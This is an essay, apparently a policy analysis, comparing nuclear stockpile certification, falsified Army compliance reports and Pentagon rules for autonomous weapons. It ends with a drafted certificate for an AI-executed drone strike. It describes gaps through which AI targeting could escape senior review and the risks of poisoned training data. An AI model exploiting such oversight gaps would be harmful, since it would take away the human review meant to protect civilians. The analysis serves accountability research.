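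The old tests also provide little evidence about the point at which a weapon fails, because designers rarely tested close to it. There is no settled way to measure how similar a new problem is to past tests. The laboratories have to rely on experienced designers to judge this, and a designer who was 30 at the last test is now 64.

Finally, the method covered only part of each weapon. In the 2007 assessment, the laboratories applied it explicitly to a single performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important. A Sandia representative told the reviewers that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". The laboratories have had 17 years since the review to extend the method, but outsiders can't easily tell how far they have succeeded because the assessments are classified.

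Rice and Weber could check companies' old statements about internal controls against later restatements. Checking the laboratory directors' letters in that way would require a nuclear explosion, even if the calculations behind them were perfect. The assessment has much better support than most certificates, but there is no record of how often the letters have been right.

Parts of an AI-executed order might suit the method. Suppose a plan puts a bomb 400 metres from a hospital, and the blast is expected to cause damage up to 250 metres away. If the bomb could land 50 metres off target and the blast could reach 50 metres further than expected, *M* is 150, *U* is 100 and the ratio is again 1.5. But that calculation assumes the planners have identified the target correctly. In 1999 American bombs accurately hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military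 supply office. The approving official could not have detected that mistake from the blast margin.

### Who can challenge the experts

The National Academies concluded that people outside the laboratories could review the laboratories' approach but couldn't analyze the results themselves, because nearly everyone with the necessary expertise worked in nuclear weapons science. They preferred that the laboratories review one another, using different models and methods.

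This compromise is sensible but imperfect. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore have some reason to find fault with each other's warheads. But they also learned from the same nuclear tests and get their money from the same agency, so they may share assumptions that a complete outsider would question.

The arrangement is also expensive. For 2027 the NNSA requested $4.57 billion for the programme that includes weapons design, certification and assessment, 38% more than Congress provided in regular appropriations for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That money covers much more than the four letters. Even so, GAO has noted that many of the programme's facilities are decades old.

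### How Army officers came to sign for work nobody did

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) describe an Army compliance system that requires far more signatures than the nuclear stockpile assessment, with far less checking to support each one. Both are retired Army officers who were then professors at the Army War College. They spoke with "scores" of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers at the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders.

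Wong and Gerras didn't report how many officers admitted to each kind of dishonesty, so their study can't show what share of Army reports are false. Army Times described their evidence as anonymous anecdotes. But the officers were admitting to their own dishonesty, which people seldom exaggerate, and the people who received the reports gave much the same account as those who wrote them.

The study's best-known figure predates these discussions and comes from an earlier War College study, which Wong published in 2002. That study added up all the training the Army required of company commanders, who typically lead 100 to 200 soldiers. The training required 297 days a year, but commanders had only 256 available, so a commander who did nothing else could have completed about 86% of it.

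Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where Army companies were going through the cycle of preparation for deployment. The companies could not complete all their mandatory training and paperwork at any of these locations.

Because the work was impossible and saying so was rarely acceptable, officers found other ways to report success. One captain described nine-soldier squads in which every soldier had to take a short online course after returning from leave. A squad would choose its smartest member to take the course nine times and collect nine certificates. Another captain's unit, while deployed, had to give quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. For this training, headquarters radioed the platoons and told them, "Don't touch girls."

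Some false statements were so routine that officers hardly noticed them. Army rules require supervisors to hold a quarterly counselling session with each officer they evaluate, and three people confirm on a form that the sessions took place. Wong and Gerras report that most of the sessions never happen and that people invent the dates, taking care to avoid weekends.

Officers usually began the discussions by denying that they had ever made a false report, but after about 20 minutes they started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box". Wong and Gerras explain this with what psychologists call ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. A false signature may trouble an officer at first, but it becomes routine paperwork with repetition. Deceiving someone is also easier from a distance. Someone who wouldn't lie to a commander's face may falsely tick a box on a form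 that seems to disappear into a computer.

Officers also had reasons that sounded honourable. They thought many of the requirements were stupid, or they wanted to protect their soldiers' leave. Most believed they could tell which reports mattered. One said that units reported enemy contact and requested casualty evacuation promptly and accurately because everyone understood what those reports were for.

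But people drew the line in different places. One captain falsified a report on a bomb blast that might have given two lieutenants brain injuries. The captain changed how far one of them had been standing from the explosion so that he wouldn't be evacuated during a handover between units, reasoning that the soldiers would die without a leader. A senior officer said that some units didn't report contact with the enemy because every report required a PowerPoint presentation on the incident.

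### Reports that nobody believed

The people who received the false reports often knew they were false. "Nobody believes the data," said one officer on the Army staff at the Pentagon. Another had submitted inaccurate figures in an earlier job. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception".

A report of this kind can be worthless even when it is true. Suppose 60 of 100 companies have completed a course and all 100 report that they have. A general who reads one company's report can be only 60% confident that the company finished, the same as without the report. If half of the other 40 companies admitted that they hadn't finished, 80 would report success, 60 of them truthfully. The general could then be 75% confident in a report of success and would also know of 20 companies that needed more time.

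Admitting it could hurt an officer, however. An officer who truthfully reported 85% for a course on human trafficking would look like a failure, because all the other company commanders had reported 100%. One officer compared colleagues competing for jobs in a shrinking Army to vultures waiting for the one person who told the truth.

Wong and Gerras recommend that leaders aim for 100% compliance but accept 85% in some reports, which is almost exactly what the 2002 figures would have allowed. They also want the Army to impose fewer requirements and to stop using officers' signatures to verify minor ones. Sampling or an audit would verify these better, and a computer could check some automatically.

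### The Army's response

The Army's own War College published the study, and the director of its research institute wrote a foreword hoping it would start a dialogue. Allen, a colleague, wrote in *Army's paradox* that it was sure to provoke discussion. In 2018 the Army secretary, Mark Esper, dropped or relaxed several training and paperwork requirements so that units could spend more time preparing for combat. This addressed what Wong and Gerras considered the main cause of false reports, but no published count appears to show whether such reports then became less common.

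The Army's history gives some reason for doubt. A 1970 War College study found inaccurate reporting "rampant throughout the Army" and quoted a captain who said that officers had to lie to satisfy impossible demands. The Army therefore knew about the problem for 45 years without solving it. New requirements also tend to pile up, because each has a sponsor who sincerely thinks it important and nobody has to add up the total.

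### Why one signature means more than the other

| | Stockpile assessment | Army compliance reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number of signatures | Four officials report once a year | Officers complete tens of thousands of counselling forms a year, besides reports on training, vehicles and supplies |
| Signer's expertise | The signer has expert staff and extensive data, but no full test | The signer often knows the facts or could easily find them out |
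| Independent challenge | Experts from other laboratories and separate military advisers | Usually little, and those who receive the reports often expect them to be inaccurate |
| Reporting bad news | The law asks for it and forbids the secretaries to change it | An honest commander risks looking worse than dishonest ones |

The second row is the most surprising. A company commander can ask nine soldiers whether they took a course, while no laboratory director can watch a warhead explode, yet the directors' statements are much better supported. A statement that the signer can't check personally may still have better evidence behind it than one the signer could easily have checked but didn't.

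The number of signatures probably matters, since an official who signs once a year can spend weeks on the decision. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the laboratories also have billions of dollars, a smaller subject and critics whom the law requires them to answer. Comparing two cases that differ in so many ways can't show which difference matters most.

A serious subject is not enough to keep people honest either. Wong and Gerras recall that at one Air Force base, nearly half the officers who would launch nuclear missiles had cheated on a test of their knowledge of the launch systems or knew about the cheating. These officers worked with the same kind of weapons as the laboratory directors, but they had no safe way to do badly on a test.

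A laboratory director who reports a problem may get money to fix it, whereas a company commander who reports one is more likely to be blamed. The prospect of money helps keep the directors honest about defects, though it could also tempt them to exaggerate. The law protects what the directors write but doesn't protect them from losing their jobs, so a president who wanted to resume testing could pressure them to find a test necessary, or at least useful. The public would not see the classified letters.

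The directors also sign for a type of weapon, not for each use of it, and the Pentagon's approval of autonomous weapons works in a similar way. No one could fit a 14-month assessment into the hours before a strike. An official who approved ten AI-executed orders a day and signed a certificate for each would sign 3,650 a year. By the second month, that official's position would be closer to the company commander's than to the laboratory director's, and the certificates could become the form-filling that lawyers warn about in corporate sub-certification. A yearly signature for the AI system, with independent checks on a sample of its orders, would avoid some of this but would not settle who is accountable for an order that goes wrong.

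## Who approves autonomous weapons and who answers for their use

The Pentagon already has senior officials approve each type of autonomous weapon and leaves each use to commanders. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which it first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. No US rule requires a person to approve every attack, as War on the Rocks points out, although officials and commentators often cite one. The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

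### Two reviews for each type

Suppose the Air Force wants to build the Sandpiper, a hypothetical drone that would circle over a desert, find enemy radar vehicles and destroy them without a person approving each strike. Before formal development begins, the drone must be approved by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. It needs a second approval before units can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

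At the first review, the officials judge only a design and some plans. They consider whether the design leaves enough room for human judgment and whether its safeguards make an unintended attack unlikely. The drone must also be able to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop and request further instructions. By the second review, there should be test results. The weapon must, according to a Department of Defense summary, have performed appropriately and reliably under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls.

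The directive's standard is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected and that failures will be rare and limited. The directive doesn't quantify this standard, which resembles the reasonable assurance that accountants aim for.

Approval covers only the weapon and the uses that the officials considered. If the Air Force substantially rewrites the Sandpiper's targeting algorithm, or wants to use it against trucks or over a city, it must repeat both reviews. But the three officials never see individual orders. They might approve the Sandpiper in 2028, and in 2031 a commander might send 40 of them into a valley where refugees camped the night before. Under the directive, that decision belongs to the people who authorise the weapon's use and operate it, who must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

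The directive does explicitly require one certification. The heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, among others, must certify that operators have been trained to use the weapon with appropriate judgment. Unfortunately, Wong and Gerras found Army officers falsely reporting that training had been completed.

### How an order can avoid the senior review

Several kinds of weapon don't need the three officials' approval. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming attacks is exempt if an operator supervises it and it fires at objects, not people. Some ships' guns work this way because a sailor would be too slow to aim at each missile. Autonomous weapons that only jam or otherwise disable equipment without physical force are also exempt.

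The largest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Whether a weapon qualifies depends on how the military intends to use it, and Just Security notes that some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If the Air Force added a button for confirming each target and did not plan to use the Sandpiper without it, the drone could be exempt from the senior review.

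This exemption matters for AI-executed orders. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 targets in an enemy's air-defence network, an official approves the list and ordinary guided missiles destroy them. The missiles are semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets, at least formally. The planning software is outside the directive if the Pentagon doesn't count it as a weapon. If the plan is instead to disable the network by hacking, the directive doesn't apply, because it excludes cyber capabilities. In either case, the three senior officials might have reviewed nothing the order depends on.

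*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force. This would close part of the gap, but the proposed definition still covers only systems that act "without further intervention by a human operator". Software that waits for an official to approve its target list would remain outside the definition, even if the official approved all 200 targets in a minute. Because of that approval, nobody more senior would have reviewed the system.

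The deputy secretary of defence can also waive most of the review, but not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need", according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The review's practical effect is unclear. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson told it in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the process.

### The rewrite that was due in September

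The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to its practice.

The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for systems that are reliable and controllable. It requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval, which would help with a problem in Ardley's accounting model. Somebody would still have to decide whether an approved change was substantial enough to need a new senior review. If the supplier updated its model every month, a busy programme office would face that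 question 12 times a year and would have an obvious reason to decide against a review.

Congress may write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence authorization act that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. In the same draft, the committee endorses autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

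Stricter rules would help only if people followed them. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October GAO report on the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which are weapons. Officials themselves say these projects don't always follow the department's guidelines closely.

### What the lawyers and testers check

Military lawyers have to review whether every new weapon is lawful in itself, including weapons that skip the senior review. A weapon fails if a treaty bans it, if its design causes needless suffering, or if nobody can aim it at a particular military target. A rifle passes, although a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner. The Sandpiper would pass if it could reliably distinguish a radar vehicle from a school bus in the conditions it was built for.

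Passing review doesn't make any particular attack lawful. The law of war also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and both can change within hours. Destroying a radar beside an apartment block might be justified just before bombers fly past it, but the same strike by the same drone might be a crime once the bombers are home. A Washington review of the Sandpiper could not have established whether a given strike would be lawful.

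The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's closest equivalent to an outside auditor. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's builders and buyers would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The office approves the test plans for the largest programmes. It also sets standards under the directive for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and for retesting them after changes.

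Suppose the Sandpiper attacks the right target in all 300 of its tests. By the formula used for Ardley's journal entries, the testers could be 95% confident that it chooses wrongly less than about 1% of the time. If the Air Force then used it 5,000 times, that would still allow nearly 50 wrong targets. The 1% also applies only if the war resembles the tests, and an enemy who learns what the drone looks for can make a bus look like a target by bolting a fake antenna onto it.

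In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. But the Senate committee's draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Such testing takes many people and a lot of time, and an office of 46 seems unlikely to manage it for more than a few weapons.

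### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling each use

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which usually means that a person must make or supervise each decision to attack. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that this control is often an illusion, because the person depends on what the sensors show, has little time and is often bad at identifying targets. Cummings preferred "meaningful human certification", in which people test the weapon rigorously and certify that it performs well enough before anyone uses it.

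Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 targets and ten are wrong. If an official approves them all, the ten wrong strikes still happen, and the approval adds only a person's signature. A better reviewer might reject half of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones, which would prevent five wrong strikes but also cancel about 50 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the strikes are for, and it is possible only if the reviewer has time and some information that the system didn't use.

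Cummings is right about the official who approves everything. The best reply is that certification happens too early to replace judgment on the day. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger, makes a version of this argument in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), where he describes leading a platoon through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Intercepted radio messages, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised an attack on it, which wounded two American soldiers.

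Ramos thinks AI might have noticed a contradiction in the reports, but doesn't conclude that a machine should have made the decision. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But a child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgment that more data and computing power won't supply. Similar predictions about AI have often been wrong. There is a stronger case for the narrower claim that testers can certify a weapon for open desert much more convincingly than for a street where people are trying to fool it.

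*The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, examines human certification and criminal responsibility. Heller objects that critics compare these weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, when psychologists find that real people under stress do neither. Comparing the weapons with real soldiers also weakens the complaint that nobody would go to prison for a machine's mistake, because soldiers usually don't go to prison for honest mistakes either.

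But the threat of punishment can matter even if prosecutions are rare, because it gives a soldier who is tempted to shoot a prisoner a reason not to. Threats can't deter the Sandpiper, so they have to apply to a person who could have built it better or refused to use it.

### Builders, buyers and investigators

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired Army officer, would place more of the responsibility on the people who develop and procure the weapon. The more autonomous a weapon is, the more its compliance with the law depends on choices made during design, testing and purchase. A commander who receives 40 Sandpipers can't retrain them and has to trust that the people who designed, tested and bought them did so properly.

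Responsibility is hard to assign because hundreds of people may have contributed, all honestly, and none could have known about the refugees in the valley. Commanders might also be less careful if they could blame the people who bought the weapon. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with the first problem by naming two officers at each company in advance, so nobody had to search the staff for someone to hold responsible. The Pentagon has recently made a similar arrangement easier. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that a Hegseth memo created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. The department also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command and intends to nominate its commander by January 7, 2027. Officials are due to discuss the command's proposed buying powers with Congress by December 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).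 A command that both bought these weapons and helped direct their use would have less opportunity to blame others.

Laura Dickinson, another law professor, argues that the debate has focused too much on criminal trials and neglected administrative accountability, which means investigations, reprimands, dismissals and changes to procedure. An investigator doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and can look at training and software as well as one person's conduct.

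In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban. The attack killed 42 people. The military's investigation found human errors and equipment failures. The military gave 16 service members administrative punishments, but none faced criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

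Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry, and its objection that the armed forces would be investigating themselves applies to Dickinson's proposal generally. They might rather blame a captain than admit that an expensive system doesn't work. The punishments can also be mild compared with the harm. Still, investigators would learn things from a bad strike that a criminal court might never reach, especially if the Senate committee's records of targeting logic and near misses existed. The proposal works least well for a civilian approving official, because the president can dismiss a civilian but no military superior can reprimand one.

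### Command responsibility and the crime nobody committed

Command responsibility is a rule of international law that makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, applies it to military commanders who knew about the crimes or "should have known". The United States hasn't joined the court, but American tribunals have used the same idea.

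American military courts have not consistently required proof that a commander knew about his troops' crimes. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death because Japanese troops under his command had killed thousands of civilians in the Philippines. Yamashita said he hadn't known about the killings, and that American attacks had cut his communications. In 1971 a court-martial tried Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The judge told the jury that Medina was responsible for his soldiers' killings only if he had actually known about them, and the jury acquitted him.

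The test in Medina's case is close to Section 906's knowledge requirement. "Should have known" is much stricter, because it covers a commander who was merely careless. A third test, which the Rome Statute applies to civilian superiors, requires that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly pointed to them, which is closer to recklessness in securities law. Under the treaty, prosecutors would therefore have to prove more against a civilian official who approved an order than against a general who approved the same one.

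None of these tests helps much when the subordinate is a machine. Suppose the Sandpiper destroys a school bus misidentified as a radar vehicle. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a drone can't have criminal intent. If the operator believed the target was a radar vehicle, nobody has committed a crime for which the commander could be responsible, even if the commander ignored three warnings about buses. The duty to punish the offender doesn't apply either, because there is no offender.

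If courts treated the drone as if it were a soldier, commanders would be liable for a machine's honest mistakes but not for a person's, unless the court had some way to decide which of the machine's mistakes counted as honest. A soldier who honestly mistook a bus for a radar vehicle, for example, wouldn't have committed this crime.

Command responsibility still works when a person beneath the commander commits a crime, such as setting the Sandpiper to hunt buses. A person who releases a weapon knowing what it will do can also be directly guilty. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Ukrainian swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, probably the first such deaths. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. If the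 person launching the swarm knew that a family was there, a prosecutor would hardly need command responsibility. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that don't depend on one person's intent, and the bus case supports them better than the swarm does.

American military law already covers some of this gap. It makes dereliction of duty a crime, and negligence can be enough to convict. An officer who had a duty to check target lists and approved them unread could be convicted even if no subordinate had done anything wrong. The penalties are light compared with those for a war crime, and the law generally doesn't apply to civilian officials.

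| Rule | Whom it covers | State of mind required | Does somebody else have to commit a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | Knowledge | No |
| Command responsibility in Medina's trial | Military commander | Knowledge | Yes |
| Command responsibility, Rome Statute | Military commander | Should have known | Yes |
| Command responsibility, Rome Statute | Civilian superior | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | Yes |
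| Dereliction of duty | US service members | Negligence | No |

### What suppliers of military AI may have to certify

The companies that sell AI to the Pentagon are closer to having to sign something like an executive's certificate. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for contractors that develop or host its AI. The framework must address risks such as poisoned training data, tampering and the theft of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Pentagon had to update Congress on the work by mid-June 2026.

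The act lets the department build this framework on its existing cybersecurity programme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Under it, a senior official of each company must affirm every year that the company meets the security requirements. A false affirmation can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and covers statements made with reckless disregard for the truth as well as those known to be false.

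If the Pentagon extends the programme to AI, a named person would regularly certify compliance with a stated standard, and the company could face heavy financial penalties if that person acted recklessly. But the certification would cover the model's security, not its choice of targets. Even if nobody ever stole or tampered with the Sandpiper's software, it could still misidentify a bus as a radar vehicle.

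Other rules deal with whether the models work. The same act requires a standard framework for assessing AI models that the department uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trump asked in his memorandum for standard methods of testing and verifying national security AI by early October. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would add testing criteria for autonomous weapons. These measures could give a future signer much better evidence. However, the memorandum has no provision for any official or executive to certify the results personally, and the Arms Control Association mentions no such duty in its account of the Senate draft.

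Suppliers have also lost some of their power to rule out uses for which their models are unfit. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by cancelling the company's federal contracts, and Anthropic sued (Freedberg, 2026, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). The department argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how the military fights, and that a company shouldn't have a veto. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the supplier often knows the most about where a model fails. Under the January policy, a supplier can still warn the Pentagon that its model is bad at choosing targets, but it can't prohibit that use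 as a condition of the sale.

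## A certificate for an AI-executed order, drafted and tested

At midnight an approving official receives an order to send 40 Sandpipers over a 20-by-15-kilometre area of desert. The Sandpiper is an invented drone that first hunted radar vehicles, and the Pentagon has since approved a version that attacks any military vehicle. From 1 a.m. to 7 a.m., each drone may find and destroy one vehicle without a person approving the strike. An AI system chose the area, the hours and the routes from satellite images, intercepted radio messages and patrol reports. The official has 30 minutes to decide.

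No US law appears to require the official to certify anything about an individual order like this one.

### The nearest published proposals

Several bills in Congress would require someone to sign for military AI, but mostly for a type of system rather than a particular order. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require written approval before the military deployed AI for a high-risk purpose such as recommending targets. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to find that the Pentagon had completed eight steps, including realistic testing, a legal review and fallback procedures. The bill would also ban most autonomous weapons that attack as the Sandpipers do, so the official could not lawfully approve this order under it.

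Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify certain autonomous weapons before units could use them.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), comes closer to covering individual orders. It would hold the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements". That officer might be a four-star general who had never seen the order. A civilian official could not fill the role. Representative Don Beyer's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would make the Pentagon identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force, but would not require them to certify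 anything.

The nearest thing to a form for a single mission is a checklist proposed in *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), from the Army War College. Staff would use it to record flight paths, the area of attack and how long the weapons may operate without human contact. Deveraux argues that Pentagon policy explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives little guidance on using them. Under the proposal, trained staff who planned a lawful attack this way would have exercised the human judgment that the policy requires.

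Deveraux also warns against keeping the decision at the highest levels. A division commander might release weapons deep in enemy territory, and a battalion commander might release less controversial weapons. A battalion commander knows the ground better than an official in Washington, but also has more at stake in the attack.

Some of these ideas may become law through the 2027 defence authorization act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The House committee's version would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then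 cover the AI system that planned the Sandpiper order as well as the drones. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee wants commanders to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase that also appears in Kelly's bill.

### Section 302 rewritten for a strike

The certificate below is an original draft for this comparison, not an official form or a published proposal. The first column condenses the six statements in Section 302 (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) and adds the one in Section 906.

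| What the executive certifies | Draft for the order | Who could truthfully sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has reviewed the report | "I have read this order, its limits and the five sub-certifications." | The approving official |
| 2. Knows of no material untruth or misleading omission | "I know of nothing false or missing in them that would matter to the decision." | The approving official |
| 3. To the officer's knowledge, the accounts are a fair picture | "I believe, on this evidence, that the targets are military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. I list my main doubts below." | The approving official, relying on the intelligence and legal sub-certifications |
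| 4. Is responsible for the controls, designed them and has evaluated them | "The command evaluated its controls on these drones within the past 90 days and found them effective. I have read its conclusions." | The head of the command for the evaluation, and the approving official only for having read it |
| 5. Has disclosed weaknesses and fraud to the auditor and audit committee | "I have told the testing office and the inspector general of every serious weakness and every false report I know of." | The approving official |
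| 6. Has disclosed later changes in the controls | "Since that evaluation, nothing significant has changed in the software, the area or the enemy's known methods, except as listed." | The approving official, relying on all but the legal sub-certification |
| Section 906: the report is right | "The drones will strike only military vehicles." | Nobody |

Clause 4 changes the most. A chief executive designs the company's controls, supervises them all year and can replace the people who run them. The approving official may have met the drones' operators for the first time that night, and could not truthfully claim to have designed or evaluated the controls. The draft therefore requires the head of the command that runs the drones to sign a full certificate for the controls every 90 days, and the approving official to sign a narrower statement for each order.

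The official also relies on five sub-certifications. Like Ardley's, they are most useful when they contain facts that somebody could check.

| Signer | Example of a specific statement |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | "The newest image is 40 minutes old and shows 30 military vehicles. On the last three nights, civilian traffic averaged one vehicle an hour." |
| Law | "I reviewed the order at 12:05. It is lawful if the intelligence statement is right." |
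| Testing | "This software version mistook 3 of 300 civilian vehicles for military ones. We did not test it in dust storms." |
| Software configuration | "I checked all 40 drones at 11:50. They carry that version and the approved limits on area and time." |
| Operations | "Every operator passed this month's practical test. The stop command worked on all 40 drones at 11:55." |

The lawyer's statement is conditional because the lawyer has not seen the road either. Even if all five people are telling the truth, the attack could still kill civilians.

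### Why nobody could sign the last line

The testers found that the software mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. How many people that endangers depends on the traffic. With one civilian vehicle an hour, six would cross the area during the order, and the chance that the drones would mistake none of them is 0.99^6, or about 94%. On a road with 50 an hour there would be 300. The drones would mistake about three of them, and the chance of no mistake would fall to 5%. If they also destroyed 28 of the 30 enemy vehicles, about one strike in ten would hit a civilian vehicle. (This assumes that the drones judge each vehicle once and that their errors are independent.)

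On the busy road, a promise to strike only military vehicles would therefore almost certainly be false. On the quiet road, the official could use the same test result to certify honestly that a mistake was unlikely, provided that the traffic count was right.

The Pentagon has faced this problem before. It developed and successfully tested a small munition that searched for its own targets, but never fielded it. A former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes said the Pentagon's leaders worried that unintended attacks would become too likely as the search area or mission length grew. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. If the Sandpipers could attack only tanks and other tracked vehicles, the official could sign with more confidence, but the enemy's supply trucks would get through.

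### Signing for something that has not happened

Ardley's officers certify a year that is over, so a statement that the coats were in the warehouse on January 31 is already true or false. At half past midnight the drones have not taken off, so any statement about what they will hit is a forecast.

Accounts contain forecasts too, such as how many customers will never pay. The US Supreme Court explained how to judge opinions of this kind in a 2015 case about Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. It held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

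Clause 3 of the draft could work the same way. An official who sincerely believed the expected harm was acceptable, but had never asked for the legal review, would have signed a misleading statement.

Forecasts also become less accurate over time, so the official's approval should lapse when its assumptions fail. The official might allow strikes only while the drones detect fewer than three civilian vehicles an hour. If refugees start along the road at 3 a.m., the drones would have to stop and request instructions. The Pentagon directive has a similar rule, that a weapon must stop if it can't stay within its commander's limits, and Schiff's bill would make that rule law. Having the approval lapse this way largely answers the objection for dangers that somebody listed in advance.

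### Errors that nobody can restate

If Ardley discovers invented stock in August, it can publish corrected accounts. That repairs only part of the damage, because investors who bought at the wrong price may never get their money back. Correcting the record after a strike on a bus repairs none of the damage.

A military certificate therefore has to do more to prevent mistakes and rely less on penalties afterwards. The official could release the drones in stages, approving four Sandpipers at 1 a.m., having analysts examine what they hit, and releasing the other 36 an hour later. If a software fault made every drone mistake buses for trucks, the drones could then destroy at most four buses, instead of 40, before somebody noticed. But the delay would give the enemy an hour's warning, and a commander who needed surprise might reasonably object.

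Another way is to collect mistakes that have not yet killed anyone. Kelly's bill would create an incident database modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which a system picked a target against its commander's intent, even if no attack followed. The military could still correct those errors, as an accountant corrects an entry before the accounts are published.

### Half an hour instead of a quarter

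Ardley's officers have nearly eight weeks between the end of the year and their signatures, while the approving official has 30 minutes. The five sub-certifications contain about a dozen facts, so spending two minutes questioning each fact would take about 24 minutes. This is feasible only if nobody has to re-examine the software or its general safety record in that time, so the 90-day certificate has to cover both.

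American presidents already sign for secret operations under time pressure. Federal law forbids a covert action unless the president has found in writing that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding first, staff must record the decision when the president makes it and complete the document within 48 hours. A finding completed afterward records who decided, but it comes too late to prevent a bad decision.

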